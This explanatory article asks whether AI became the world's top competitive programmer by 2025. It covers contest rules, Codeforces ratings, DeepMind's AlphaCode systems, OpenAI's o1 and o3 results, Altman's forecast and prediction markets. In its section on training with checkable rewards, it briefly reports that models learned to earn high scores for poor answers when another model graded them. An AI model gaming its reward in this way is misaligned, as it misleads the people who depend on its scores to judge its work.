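# Whether AI became the world's top competitive programmer by 2025, and what counts as evidence

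## Programming contests and how they rank people

In February 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that one of the company's models might be the world's number one competitive programmer by the end of that year. Whether any AI system became number one depends partly on what the term means, because competitive programming has several championships and a rating list that changes every week or so.

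In competitive programming, contestants write programs to solve set algorithmic problems under a time limit. They send each program to the judge, a system that runs it on hidden tests and immediately returns a short verdict. Nobody reads the code. *FAIR*, a study of how AI is changing the contests (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), lists the usual verdicts as Accepted, Wrong Answer and Time Limit Exceeded. A correct program can still get Time Limit Exceeded if it runs too slowly.

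### A small problem, solved twice

In one problem, a program is given a target and a row of up to 200,000 whole numbers, possibly including negatives. It has two seconds to count the stretches of consecutive numbers that add up to the target. For the row 1, 2, 3, −3, 3 and the target 3, the answer is 5: the first two numbers, the first four, the last three, and each of the 3s alone.

The obvious program tries every starting point, moves right one number at a time while keeping a sum, and adds one to its count whenever the sum equals the target. This gives the right answer, but a row of n numbers has n(n+1)/2 stretches, which is 15 for the five-number example and about 20 billion for a row of 200,000. A modern machine performs very roughly a billion such steps a second, so the program needs about 20 seconds, ten times the limit. Tidier code won't make it fast enough, because doubling the length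 of the row quadruples the work.

The fast program keeps a running total from the left end. The sum of any stretch is the total at its end minus the total just before its start. So when the running total is T, the number of stretches that end there and hit the target is the number of earlier totals equal to T minus the target. The program finds that number with one look-up in a dictionary of past totals. In the example, the totals are 0, 1, 3, 6, 3, 6, and the look-ups after the opening 0 return 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2, which again add up to 5. A full-size row takes 200,000 look-ups, which finish in a small fraction of a second.

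The second program is hardly longer than the first. The contest tests whether somebody sees the trick and then gets the details right under pressure.

Problems at the top level need several such steps in a row, and even very strong competitors differ in which ones they can solve. 网易's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes a two-hour online round on 21 November 2026 with seven problems and 519 entrants, all well above average. In one problem, the letters of every rotation of a string of up to 100,000 letters were rearranged by the same fixed permutation, and entrants had to find which two results matched for longest from the start. Comparing every pair would have taken longer than the contest, and only 58 people solved the problem. Eleven people attempted a harder problem, about a two-player game with pieces of different sizes. The second- and third-place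 entrants both failed it, and the winner, who competes as Kevin114514, solved it with ten minutes left.

### The school and university championships

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the championship for school pupils. Under its statutes, contestants must be no older than twenty on 1 July of the contest year. Nearly 400 contestants from more than 90 countries and regions took part in the 2026 Olympiad in Tashkent, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026).

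Contestants work alone for two days, with three tasks and five hours each day. Each task is worth 100 points, for a maximum of 600. The setters split it into subtasks, many of which are the same problem under easier conditions. For the counting problem above, they might offer 30 points for rows of up to 5,000 numbers, where there are only 12.5 million stretches to try, and 70 for the full size. The slow program would then earn 30 points.

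A submission's score on a subtask is its lowest score on any test in that subtask, and a contestant keeps their best score on each subtask across all submissions. The IOI rules for 2026 give the example of a contestant whose first program earns 30 and 10 points on two subtasks and whose second earns 0 and 40. The total is 70, though neither program scored more than 40. Failed attempts carry no penalty, but contestants are limited to 50 submissions per task and, for most of the day, one a minute. Time limits are also generous, for example double what the intended solution needs, so a program that runs out of time has probably used the wrong method.

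Xu Qiwen of China won the 2026 IOI with 498.27 points. Roughly the top twelfth of contestants get gold. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) gives the gold cut-off as 438.3 points in 2025 and 361.12 in 2026. A score of 430 would therefore have missed gold in 2025 but cleared the cut-off by almost 70 points in 2026. Raw IOI points are hard to interpret without knowing how human contestants did on the same six tasks.

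In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three university students share one computer for five hours. The 2025 World Finals had 12 problems. The ICPC gives no partial credit, so a program that fails even one hidden test earns nothing, and the slow solution to the counting problem would earn nothing either. Teams are ranked by the number of problems they solve, and ties go to the team with less penalty time. Each solved problem adds to a team's penalty time the minute at which the judge accepted the solution, plus 20 minutes for every earlier wrong submission to that problem.

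Kattis' *ICPC North America Championship 2021* gives an example of how the penalty is calculated. A contestant solves problem A at minute 30 after two failed tries, and problem C at minute 45 after one. Each of these failed tries adds 20 minutes, so the penalty is (30 + 40) + (45 + 20), or 135 minutes. The contestant also fails problem B three times, but those tries don't count because the contestant never solves it.

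Because one more solved problem outweighs any amount of penalty time, teams keep submitting solutions they are unsure of until the end. St. Petersburg State University won the 2025 finals with 11 problems solved. One of them was accepted on the third try at minute 298 of 300, according to the standings reproduced in pykello's *49th ICPC World Finals Results*. That problem accounted for 338 of the team's 1,478 penalty minutes.

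Under ICPC rules, each institution may send only one team to the World Finals, and no one may compete in more than two finals. The ICPC calendar now lists the 2026 finals for April 2027 in Dubai, so the 2025 standings are the most recent.

### AtCoder, and problems without a right answer

AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, holds its World Tour Finals every year in Tokyo. It invites 12 finalists in each of two divisions, algorithm and heuristic, and they must attend in person. Qualification depends on the site's own contests from the year before, where a win earns 100 points, second place 75, and third 60, down to 1 point for thirtieth.

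The algorithm division judges a program as right or wrong on each test, much like the contests above, but it weights problems differently. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* had five problems worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points, with ties settled by time and a five-minute penalty for each wrong attempt. Somebody who solved only one 2,500-point problem would finish above somebody who solved only the two 900-point problems, so choosing what to attempt is a large part of the contest.

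A heuristic contest sets an optimisation problem that has no practical exact solution, and ranks entrants by how good their answers are. Suppose a fleet of vans must deliver 1,000 parcels, each within its own time slot, and the program has two seconds to plan the routes. Nobody can find the best plan in that time, or prove that a given plan is the best, but any legal plan gets a score. A program whose routes total 9,400 kilometres ranks above one whose routes total 9,500, and its author can spend the rest of the contest trying to reach 9,350. The work is more experimental than in an algorithm contest, because entrants repeatedly change their programs, measure the results and keep the changes that help.

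The type of contest affects what a win can show. In an algorithm contest, only time separates entrants who solve every problem. A heuristic contest has no known maximum score, so scores can still separate entrants who would all get full marks in an algorithm contest. But a heuristic final usually has only one problem, so the winning margin may reflect a good guess about which kind of search suits that problem.

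### Codeforces and its rating

The three championships are held at most once a year. Codeforces, which Pan and colleagues call the largest and most influential online platform, holds rounds throughout the year that people enter from home. One round announced for April 2026 had eight problems, lasted two and a half hours and counted towards every participant's rating (CutieSmileHaruka, 2026, *Spectral::Cup 2026 Round 1 (Codeforces Round 1094, Div. 1 + Div. 2)*). Supervision is weak because people compete from home. At the IOI and the ICPC, as Pan and colleagues note, staff search the contestants and cut them off from the internet, which Codeforces cannot do.

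What Codeforces has and the championships lack is one number per person. Its tiers run from Newbie, up to 1199, to Legendary Grandmaster, from 3000. The number comes from a version of the Elo system, which chess players use. For two entrants A and B with ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that A finishes above B (in chess, A's expected score) is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Two entrants with equal ratings each have an expected score of one half. A lead of 200 points gives the stronger entrant about 76 per cent, according to lecture notes from the University at Buffalo. If one entrant is rated 2727 and the other 3985, the gap is 1,258 points, and dividing by 400 gives 3.145. Ten to the power 3.145 is about 1,396, so the weaker entrant's expected score is 1/(1 + 1,396), or about 0.0007. This means the weaker entrant should finish ahead roughly once in 1,400 rounds.

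That figure is best read as "almost never". It depends heavily on the shape of the assumed curve when the rating gap is this large. A bell curve that matches the Elo formula at a 200-point gap would put the same chance below one in 200,000. Few competitors with ratings that far apart meet in conditions where the formula could be checked.

A round has hundreds of entrants, so Codeforces has to turn these paired chances into expected places. The site's founder, MikeMirzayanov, described the method when he introduced the rating in 2010. Before updating ratings, the system calculates each contestant's expected place by adding up their chances of losing to each other entrant, then adding one. A contestant's rating rises if they place better than expected and falls if they place worse, and it changes more when the difference is larger. The points scored on the problems affect ratings only by determining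 the order of finish.

A Codeforces rating measures how someone places against whoever else took part, not against a fixed standard of skill. If a person rated 3000 enters a round with 1,000 others who are all rated 1000, their expected place is 1.01, and winning adds almost nothing to their rating. If the others are all rated 2999, the expected place is about 500, and winning raises the rating much more, even though the person and the problems could be the same in both cases.

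The rating scale also shifts over time, so a rating of 3800 may not mean the same thing in different years. The original design kept the sum of all ratings constant from round to round, but a user commenting under the founder's post later found that one top-division round had removed 969 points from the total.

### The top of the list

To lead this list, an AI would have to pass the highest human rating, which has changed over the years. Gennady Korotkevich of Belarus, who competes as tourist, held the record for years. He reached 3979 in January 2022, according to tryharderforioi100, a user of the site. On 30 August 2024 he became the first person above 4000, with a rating of 4009. Another contestant, jiangly, then passed him with 4039.

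Neither peak lasted. *Will an AI model achieve superhuman ELO on Codeforces*, a question on the forecasting site Manifold, used 3985 as the best human rating on 31 December 2024 and compared it with 2727 for OpenAI's o3 model. These are the two numbers in the example above. The o3 rating is an estimate, meaning it comes from simulated or unofficial participation. The human rating of 3985 was the highest on that one day, and was already 54 points below the record.

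It has since dropped further. In a snapshot of the list from some time after July 2025, a contestant called Benq led with 3792, jiangly was third with 3631 and tourist was eighth with 3428. According to 网易, Kevin114514 was rated 3659 going into the November 2026 round described earlier. An entrant rated 2727 would have an expected score of about 0.002 against a leader rated 3792, three times the expected score against one rated 3985, without having improved. Anyone who claims that a machine has passed the best human on Codeforces should therefore specify the person and the date.

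### Why there is no world's best

Even a settled lead on Codeforces would only make someone the best at Codeforces rounds. The Competitive Programming Hall Of Fame, a site that collects results, lists seven international finals between May and September 2025, including the IOI in Bolivia, the ICPC in Azerbaijan and both AtCoder divisions in Japan. No organization ranks these contests against each other or combines their titles into one.

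The contests could not easily be united, because they admit different people and require different things. Korotkevich, whom many regard as the greatest competitive programmer ever, won six IOI gold medals in a row and the ICPC World Finals of 2013 and 2015. He is now 32, more than a decade too old for the IOI, and his two World Finals appearances bar him from the ICPC. The winner of either contest in a given year has therefore beaten only the best of those eligible to compete.

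Team contests make it even harder to rank individuals. In May 2026, Korotkevich, Andrew He and Kevin Sun won the Universal Cup finals in Shanghai, against a field of 23 teams, by solving eight problems. The win is strong evidence of their ability as a team, but weaker evidence of any one member's ability. An ICPC title also belongs to three people who have learned to share a keyboard. It is unclear what that constraint would mean for a computer program.

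Rankings also depend on the length of the contest and the kind of problem. A two-hour round rewards speed on problems that a strong contestant can finish in minutes, while a five-hour final leaves time for an idea that takes hours to work out. Heuristic contests reward patience with problems that nobody fully solves. Some people excel at more than one of these, but the leader on Codeforces, the IOI champion and the AtCoder heuristic champion are normally different people.

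## AI in programming contests from 2022 to 2024

Before 2022, language models could complete short pieces of code from a clear description, but they solved only a few per cent of contest problems. By early 2025, OpenAI estimated that one of its models would rank among the 200 best active competitors on Codeforces. The first systems to make progress wrote enormous numbers of programs and chose carefully among them. A different kind of training led later systems to reason at length before writing each program.

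### AlphaCode

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaCode in February 2022. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind trained a model first on 715 gigabytes of public code, then on about 13,000 contest problems with human solutions. Each solution was labelled correct or incorrect, and many were incorrect. When AlphaCode worked on a new problem, its prompt always included the "correct" label, which steered it towards programs like those that had passed.

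Even so, the model rarely wrote a correct program at the first attempt, so DeepMind had it write up to a million per problem. To vary the programs, DeepMind had it write half in Python and half in C++, and put random difficulty ratings and topic tags in the prompts. If each attempt at a problem has a one in 100,000 chance of being correct, ten attempts will almost certainly all fail, but a million will almost certainly include at least one correct program, and ten on average.

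The hard part is finding those ten correct programs. DeepMind let AlphaCode submit at most ten programs per problem, chosen without seeing the hidden tests. The system first ran every program on the example tests in the problem statement and discarded those that failed, about 99 per cent of them. In the example above, 10,000 programs would remain, ten of them correct, and ten random picks would include a correct one about 1 per cent of the time. For roughly one in ten real problems, no program passed the example tests.

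AlphaCode then grouped the remaining programs by their outputs. A second model wrote new test inputs, without the correct answers, and the system ran each program on them and put those with identical outputs in the same cluster. In the counting problem described earlier, a correct program outputs 5 for the row 1, 2, 3, −3, 3, while one that leaves out the opening 0 outputs 3, so that row would put them in different clusters. AlphaCode submitted one program from each cluster, starting with the largest. Li and colleagues suggest that this order works because correct programs tend to give the same outputs, while programs can be wrong in many ways.

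When AlphaCode generated 100,000 programs per problem, clustering raised the share of problems that its largest model solved on DeepMind's validation set only from 28.2 to 31.8 per cent. Perfect selection would have raised the share much further, which means AlphaCode often wrote a correct program but did not submit it.

Writing more programs per problem also raised the share solved, from 21.0 per cent with 1,000 programs to 34.2 per cent with a million. If each further tenfold increase had added the same average gain, solving half the problems would have taken about four billion programs per problem. But the last tenfold increase had already added less than the two before it.

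DeepMind tested AlphaCode by simulating its participation in ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. It submitted AlphaCode's selected programs to the Codeforces judge and worked out where they would have placed. On average AlphaCode ranked in the top 54.3 per cent, slightly below the middle of the field, with results ranging from the top 20.9 per cent to the top 73.9 per cent. The rankings also depended on how long DeepMind assumed AlphaCode would take. With the largest possible time penalties, its average rank would have fallen to the top 77.2 per cent.

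The corresponding estimated rating was 1238, higher than 72 per cent of users who had competed in the previous six months. This looks better than a place just below the middle because, according to Li and colleagues, stronger competitors enter contests more often, so the typical entrant is better than the typical user.

AlphaCode had not simply memorised the answers. All its training data was older than the test problems, and a search for shared stretches of code found no sign that it was copying solutions from that data. In DeepMind's *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022), Codeforces founder Mike Mirzayanov compared AlphaCode to "a promising new competitor". DeepMind called the system "far from winning competitions". It mostly solved the easier problems in each contest, and nobody had yet entered it in a live contest.

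### AlphaCode 2

GPT-4 was a stronger general model than AlphaCode but had a much lower Codeforces rating. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put the rating at 392, below the 5th percentile, though GPT-4 scored around the top 10 per cent on a simulated bar exam. It solved 31 of 41 easy problems from the practice site LeetCode, but only 3 of 45 hard ones. GPT-4 had no special training for these tests. AlphaCode's contest training and its million attempts probably contributed a great deal to its higher rating.

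DeepMind combined the two approaches in AlphaCode 2, which Leblond and colleagues (2023) describe in *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report*. DeepMind started from Gemini Pro, Google's general-purpose language model, and trained several versions of it on about 15,000 contest problems and 30 million human programs. Together, these versions wrote up to a million programs per problem. About 5 per cent, an average of 50,000 per problem, passed the example tests. The system grouped these into clusters and kept the ten largest.

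AlphaCode 2 added a scoring model, a second copy of Gemini Pro trained to estimate how likely a program was to be correct. It used this model to pick the highest-scoring program in each of the ten clusters. The choice can matter because programs in a cluster are known to agree only on the inputs tried. One might still be too slow on a full-size input or fail on a rare case.

AlphaCode 2 solved 43 per cent of 77 problems from 12 Codeforces contests, compared with 25 per cent for the original AlphaCode. DeepMind estimated that AlphaCode 2 outperformed 85 per cent of entrants on average, compared with 46 per cent for the original, and more than 99.5 per cent in its two best contests. It needed about 100 programs per problem to match the original's result with a million.

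Most of this gain seems to have come from better programs, since a hundred attempts leave few to choose from. Leblond and colleagues attribute much of the gain to Gemini, but they changed the training data and the selection method at the same time and published no test that separates the effects of the three changes.

The contests used to test AlphaCode 2 were either Division 2 rounds, which Codeforces intends for people below its top tiers, or rounds open to both divisions. Beating 85 per cent of those entrants is far short of beating the leaders. Leblond and colleagues acknowledged that "a lot more remains to be done" before a system could reliably match the best human coders, and that AlphaCode 2 was too expensive to run at scale.

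### Training on problems that a computer can check

Both AlphaCode systems learned mainly from programs that people had written. In reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, the model instead attempts problems itself, an automatic test checks whether each attempt is correct, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Contest problems are well suited to this method because a computer can mark millions of attempts without a human having to write an example solution or read the results.

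OpenAI has published little about how it trains its reasoning models, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, the model writes 16 replies, each containing some reasoning followed by an answer. If the question is a contest problem, a computer runs the program in each reply on a set of tests. The method then compares each reply's reward with the others in its group:

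A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r_i is the reward for reply i, and A_i determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that reply. Suppose 4 of the 16 programs pass and earn 1, and the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A_i is about +1.73 for each passing reply and −0.58 for each failing one. Training then makes the passing replies more probable and the failing ones less probable. If all 16 fail, their rewards are the same, so the model has no difference to learn from. The model therefore learns most from problems it can solve some of the time.

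The reward depends on the final answer, but training adjusts the whole reply, including the reasoning. Nobody has to show the model what good reasoning looks like. If the model's replies are more often correct when it double-checks a step, training makes double-checking more common.

DeepSeek tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which at this stage had not been trained on human examples of step-by-step reasoning. During training, its replies grew longer, often to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), and it began to go back over its steps and try other approaches. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

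DeepSeek used fixed rules to mark these answers because it had found that models learned to get high scores for poor answers when another trained model did the marking. Fixed tests are harder to exploit, but an incorrect program can still pass if the tests are incomplete.

### o1 and the 2024 Olympiad

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*. It was the company's first model to write out a long private chain of reasoning before answering, and its results improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent reasoning. OpenAI also trained a version for programming contests, o1-ioi, and built a selection procedure around it that closely resembled AlphaCode's.

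OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) rates these systems and the later o3 on the same scale. The ratings are estimates from simulated Codeforces contests, with up to ten submissions per problem.

| System | Estimated rating | Percentile |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, without long reasoning | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, after extra training on programming | 1807 | 93rd |
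| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, with the full selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

These percentiles don't match DeepMind's. AlphaCode's rating of 1238 had put it above 72 per cent of recent users, while o1-preview's slightly higher rating put it above only 62 per cent. The rating gains within the table are still informative. Extra training on programming raised the rating by 134 points. Choosing better among the programs added another 407, of which 285 came from rejecting programs that failed the public tests.

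o1-ioi also entered a real competition. At the 2024 IOI in Egypt, it had the contestants' ten hours for the same six problems, and the same limit of 50 submissions per problem. A member of the IOI's technical committee hosted a portal where OpenAI could submit its programs. Unlike the Codeforces simulations, this was a live run.

OpenAI's engineers had decided in advance how the system would use its attempts. They split each problem into its subtasks and had o1-ioi write 10,000 programs for each one. The model also wrote programs to generate random test inputs and check that they followed the rules. The system clustered the 10,000 programs by their outputs on these inputs, much as AlphaCode had done, then ranked the clusters with a learned scoring function, deducting points for failed tests. It submitted programs for the hardest subtask first and moved on whenever it solved one. After solving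 an easier subtask, it could also reject programs for a harder one if they disagreed with the accepted solution.

o1-ioi scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. According to the statistics site of the International Olympiad in Informatics, bronze required 216.97 points and gold 359.71, so o1-ioi missed a medal by less than four points. If it had submitted 50 random programs per problem, it would have averaged 156 points.

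OpenAI then tried the same problems with a limit of 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection procedure. The score rose to 362.14, just above the gold cut-off. No human contestant could have earned a medal this way. With that many submissions, o1-ioi did not have to pick out its correct programs, because the judge's scoring identified them. The higher score still shows that o1-ioi had often written better programs than the ones it selected. The hand-built selection procedure had scored 57 points more than random choice, little more than a quarter of the gain possible with better choices.

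With 200 times the permitted submissions, the system scored 362.14 points across the six problems. It fully solved only one, for 100 points, and scored 79.64 and 71.5 on two others and between 30 and 44 on each of the remaining three. A member of OpenAI's reasoning team who posts on Codeforces as yummy published the programs and their scores, and wrote that there was "still a ways to go until top human performance".

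A commenter asked whether the model tested its programs by writing a slow but reliable solution and comparing the two, which human competitors call stress testing. yummy replied that it would be "super cool" if a model could one day do this without people designing the procedure.

### o3 and the end of the hand-built procedure

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 with a Codeforces rating of 2727, but initially gave few details. The next day, Codeforces user raoxj (2024) wrote in *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models* that it was unclear how to interpret the number. A paper OpenAI published in February 2025 explained the method and gave a slightly different rating, 2724.

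In one of the paper's examples, o3 writes a simple brute-force program, runs it on small random inputs and checks that a faster program gives the same answers. For the counting problem, this would mean trying every stretch in a row of perhaps ten numbers and comparing the count with the one from the running-total method. The slow program is easy to get right, so a disagreement usually exposes a bug in the fast one. OpenAI's engineers had built a test-generation procedure around o1-ioi, and o3 had learned to do part of that work itself.

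OpenAI then tested a later version of o3 on the six problems from the 2024 IOI. The test took place after the contest, but the problems were newer than the model's training data, and OpenAI also searched that data for them. o3 received each problem whole, not split into subtasks, and wrote 1,024 solutions to it, of which OpenAI submitted the 50 that had used the most computing. o3 scored 395.64, comfortably above the gold cut-off and 182.64 points more than o1-ioi had scored under the same submission limit.

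OpenAI concluded that large-scale reinforcement learning could replace hand-built strategies. If a model can learn how to check its work, engineers don't need to design a new procedure for every kind of contest. The comparison between o3 and o1-ioi supports much of this conclusion, because o3 beat o1-ioi with a much simpler procedure and at most about a tenth as many programs. But o3 also had more training and more recent data. OpenAI gave no score for o3 with o1-ioi's selection procedure, so the experiment doesn't show whether that procedure would have improved o3's results.

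o3 hadn't stopped relying on selection, either. Its Codeforces rating came from 1,162 attempts at each problem, with a learned scoring function choosing up to ten to submit. OpenAI's problem-by-problem results show how much this mattered. o3 solved 73 of 102 problems, but on 13 of those 73, fewer than one attempt in ten was correct. On one problem, only 6 of the 1,162 attempts worked, and the system still submitted a correct one first. Ten random picks would have solved that problem about 5 per cent of the time.

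Later evidence also suggests that hand-built selection remained useful, at least for weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) report a retrospective run on the 2025 IOI in which gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, wrote 5,000 programs per subtask. Choosing submissions at random gave 300.10 points, a bronze-level score. Choosing the programs with the longest reasoning, much as OpenAI had done with o3, gave only 277.36. Clustering the programs and having the same model compare them in pairs, as in a tournament, raised the score to 446.75, enough for gold.

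The o3 results were still remarkable for a general model. OpenAI estimated that o3 ranked among the top 200 active Codeforces competitors, and Sam Altman's forecast in February 2025 extrapolated from a series of such rankings. But the o3 results came from 12 simulated contests. To account for speed, OpenAI gave o3 the median score of the people who had solved each problem after the same number of failed attempts. OpenAI said this was less favourable to o3 than using the model's real thinking time on a large cluster.

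o3's abilities were also uneven. It solved a problem that Codeforces rated 3400, near the top of the site's difficulty scale, but failed one rated 2000, where only one of its 1,162 attempts was correct. The best people in OpenAI's comparison solved more than 85 per cent of the problems in the contests they entered, against about 72 per cent for o3. The only live result among these systems was still o1-ioi's, in the middle of a field of school pupils.

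## The forecast of early 2025

Altman made his forecast on 3 February 2025 at the University of Tokyo, where he and Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, met 36 students, according to the university's *Dialogue at UTokyo GlobE #14* (2025). He used competitive programming to show how fast reinforcement learning was improving OpenAI's models. He said the company's first reasoning model had been about the millionth best competitive programmer in the world, a later model had reached the top 10,000, and o3, in December 2024, was 175th. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO says merging LLM scaling and reasoning* quotes him as saying that internal testing now showed a rank of "around 50" and that "maybe we'll hit number one by the end of this year".

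OpenAI had already tested the model that he said ranked near 50th, so that claim was either true or false when he made it. When he predicted first place, he was guessing about a model that did not exist yet.

### The place near 50th

Altman's statement was the only public evidence of the newest model's performance. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, which OpenAI published the same month, covers no model later than o3. Altman did not say how many contests the internal benchmark covered, how many programs the model wrote per problem, or how OpenAI accounted for speed.

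Competitive programmers had worried about this kind of private test since o1. In September 2024, a commenter on a post by the Codeforces user sberens looked forward to Hacker Cup, Meta's annual contest, because it accepted AI entries and so would remove the need for a "custom environment that may or may not be biased". Another commenter doubted that OpenAI would enter.

The older rankings in Altman's list are easier to check. *2024 Codeforces Rating Distribution + rating percentiles*, a count by a user of the site, covers 89,352 active users, defined as people who had entered at least six contests and had competed in the past six months. OpenAI put o3 at the 99.8th percentile and o1 at the 89th, which are about 179th and 9,800th on a list of that length. Both fit what Altman said, so he probably took his rankings from the Codeforces list.

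A rank of one millionth does not fit the list, which has fewer than 90,000 names. At the 62nd percentile, o1-preview would have been about 34,000th. Altman may have been thinking of an earlier model or a much larger population of programmers, or he may just have been rounding for effect.

| Altman's place | Likely system | Place implied by OpenAI's percentile | Rating |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| About 1,000,000th | o1-preview | 34,000th | 1258 |
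| Top 10,000 | o1 | 9,800th | 1673 |
| 175th | o3 | 179th | 2727 |
| Around 50th | Unnamed internal model | not published | about 3050 |
| 1st | None yet | | about 4000 |

The rating of 3050 is an estimate. About 63 people on the 2024 list had ratings of 3000 or more, so 50th place corresponded to a rating slightly above 3000. An error of up to 100 points in either direction in OpenAI's simulation could have put the model anywhere from about 34th to 73rd.

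### From 50th to first

The rankings Altman gave improved by a factor of 100, then 57, then 3.5. On those numbers alone, progress had slowed sharply before the hardest step, from 50th to first, which required a further factor of 50.

Moving up one place also takes more rating points near the top. In a top-ten list from September 2024, shown beside a user's post called *2023 Codeforces Rating Distribution*, first place is rated 4009, second 3773 and tenth 3447. Climbing the 125 places from 175th to 50th takes about 320 points, or fewer than three per place. Climbing the 49 places from 50th to first takes about 960 points, or roughly 20 per place, and 236 of those points separate second from first.

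Under the Elo formula, these gaps mean that the person in 175th place should finish above the person in 50th about one round in seven, and the person in 50th should finish above the leader about one round in 250. Somebody rated 3050 who entered a round with all ten people on that list would usually finish last. To hold a rating of 4009 against the other nine, the leader has to finish about second on average.

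The forecast looks less wild given how quickly the models were gaining points. On the Codeforces list, a tenfold improvement in rank takes a roughly constant number of points, about 600 between o1 and o3 and about 570 between 175th place and first. Improving by a factor of 50 near the top therefore required slightly fewer points than the factor of 57 that OpenAI had just covered. o3's rating was about 1,050 points higher than o1's, and OpenAI unveiled it on Friday, 20 December 2024 (Fortune, 2024), only 14 weeks after announcing o1.

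Progress also slowed less than Altman's list suggests. The factor of 100 starts from the doubtful millionth place. The factor of 3.5 covers only the 45 days between the o3 announcement and the Tokyo talk, when the internal model gained about 320 points, or seven a day. Reaching 4009 by 31 December needed another 960 points in 331 days, or about three a day, so the forecast would still have come true if OpenAI's progress had slowed by half.

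OpenAI's earlier gains had come from more reinforcement learning and more computing on each problem. Neither had visibly reached its limit by early 2025, so there was also a technical reason to expect further gains.

This argument's weak point is that it treats all rating points alike. A model trained by reinforcement learning on checkable rewards learns little from problems it never solves, and the points between 3000 and 4000 come largely from problems that models almost never solved. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a 2025 benchmark for which olympiad medalists analysed the models' failed programs, reported that the best model solved 53 per cent of the medium problems and none of the hard ones, with one attempt per problem and no external tools.

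That was a harsher test than OpenAI's, in which o3 could run its own code and made more than a thousand attempts at each problem. But hard problems separate the leaders from the people in 50th place. Altman told the same audience in Tokyo that the latest model was "not so good at going to invent totally new algorithms". Contest problems rarely need an algorithm that is new to science, but the hardest need a combination of ideas that the contestant has not seen before. It was unclear how well models would learn to find such combinations from more training of the same kind.

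Announcement dates are also a poor measure of how fast the models improved. OpenAI may have had o3's results for weeks before publishing them, in which case the internal model's gain took longer than 45 days. Still, if the internal model really was near 50th, the required pace was low enough that "maybe" seems a fair word for the forecast.

### What forecasters expected

Forecasters had considered similar questions for years, and before 2025 most of them expected the answer to be no. On Metaculus, a site that combines its users' probability estimates, 186 forecasters gave a 1 per cent chance in response to *In 2023 will AI win a programming competition?* Another 489 gave about the same answer to *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* (RyanBeck, 2024), and both forecasts were right.

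Manifold's users bet play money, called mana and written Ṁ, and the price of a bet serves as the probability. In September 2024, traders on Manifold's *Will AI outcompete best humans in competitive programming* gave a 7 per cent chance that this would happen that year. A related question, on whether an AI would beat the best humans in any one of the IOI, the ICPC or Codeforces before 2025, stood at 14 per cent.

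A few months later, forecasts were very different. On 9 January 2025, Manifold traders put the chance that an AI would pass the top human's Codeforces rating of 3985 by 31 December 2025 at 69 per cent. The obvious explanation for the change is o3's rating, published three weeks earlier. The price had dropped to 42 per cent by 31 January, was back at 68 per cent in early April, and was down to 25 per cent on 12 July.

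On Manifold's *Top score on codeforces by an AI model*, traders bet on which of seven ranges would contain the best AI rating at the end of 2025. On 12 April they put 72 per cent on 4000 or more, up from 66 per cent eight days earlier. They gave 8 per cent to each of the two ranges between 3500 and 4000, and about 5 per cent in total to everything below 3250. Most traders thought an AI would go well past the best humans, and few expected it to finish just short of 4000.

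Manifold's users distinguished between contest ratings and programming ability. On the same day, they gave only a 30 per cent chance that AI would surpass all living humans in coding by January 2027, although that deadline was a year later.

The Metaculus forecasters were more cautious about a goal that sounds easier. Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021) collects forecasts of when an AI will solve that share of coding problems on its first try. On 22 February 2025 the median answer of 139 forecasters was 28 February 2027, and the middle half of the forecast ran from June 2025 to November 2029. An AI could pass that mark and still do worse than the best people, who solved more than 85 per cent of the problems in OpenAI's comparison, though not always on the first try.

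That median was probably out of date. The question had been open on Metaculus since June 2021, and it still had 139 forecasters a month later. Those who made their predictions before o1 existed may never have updated them.

### How much the percentages mean

The Manifold market had far too little trading for its prices to be good evidence of doubts in late January or of renewed confidence by April, after Altman's talk on 3 February. The 69 per cent in early January came from three traders and Ṁ72 in bets. Manifold was offering new users Ṁ1,000, so a single newcomer could have bet about 14 times as much as those three traders combined. The fall to 42 per cent came from three more traders and another Ṁ112.

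Each bet on Manifold moves the price, and in a small market one bet can move it a long way. Traders who think the price is wrong have little reason to correct it when they could win only a few dozen units of play money. The July figure of 25 per cent deserves more weight, because by then 25 people had traded Ṁ2,269. That market was still tiny compared with the site's question on whether an AI would win IOI gold before 2025, which drew 245 traders and Ṁ250,000.

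Larger markets on the site have a decent but not outstanding record. *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares forecasts from a contest with fifty questions and about 3,300 entrants. Manifold's markets on those questions averaged around 150 traders, and their prices would have placed in the 89th percentile of the contest. The median guess of 150 randomly chosen entrants would have done better. Metaculus reached the 99.5th percentile. These results are little guide to the accuracy of a market with three traders, because its price is closer to one person's opinion than to a crowd's judgement.

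### What would have counted

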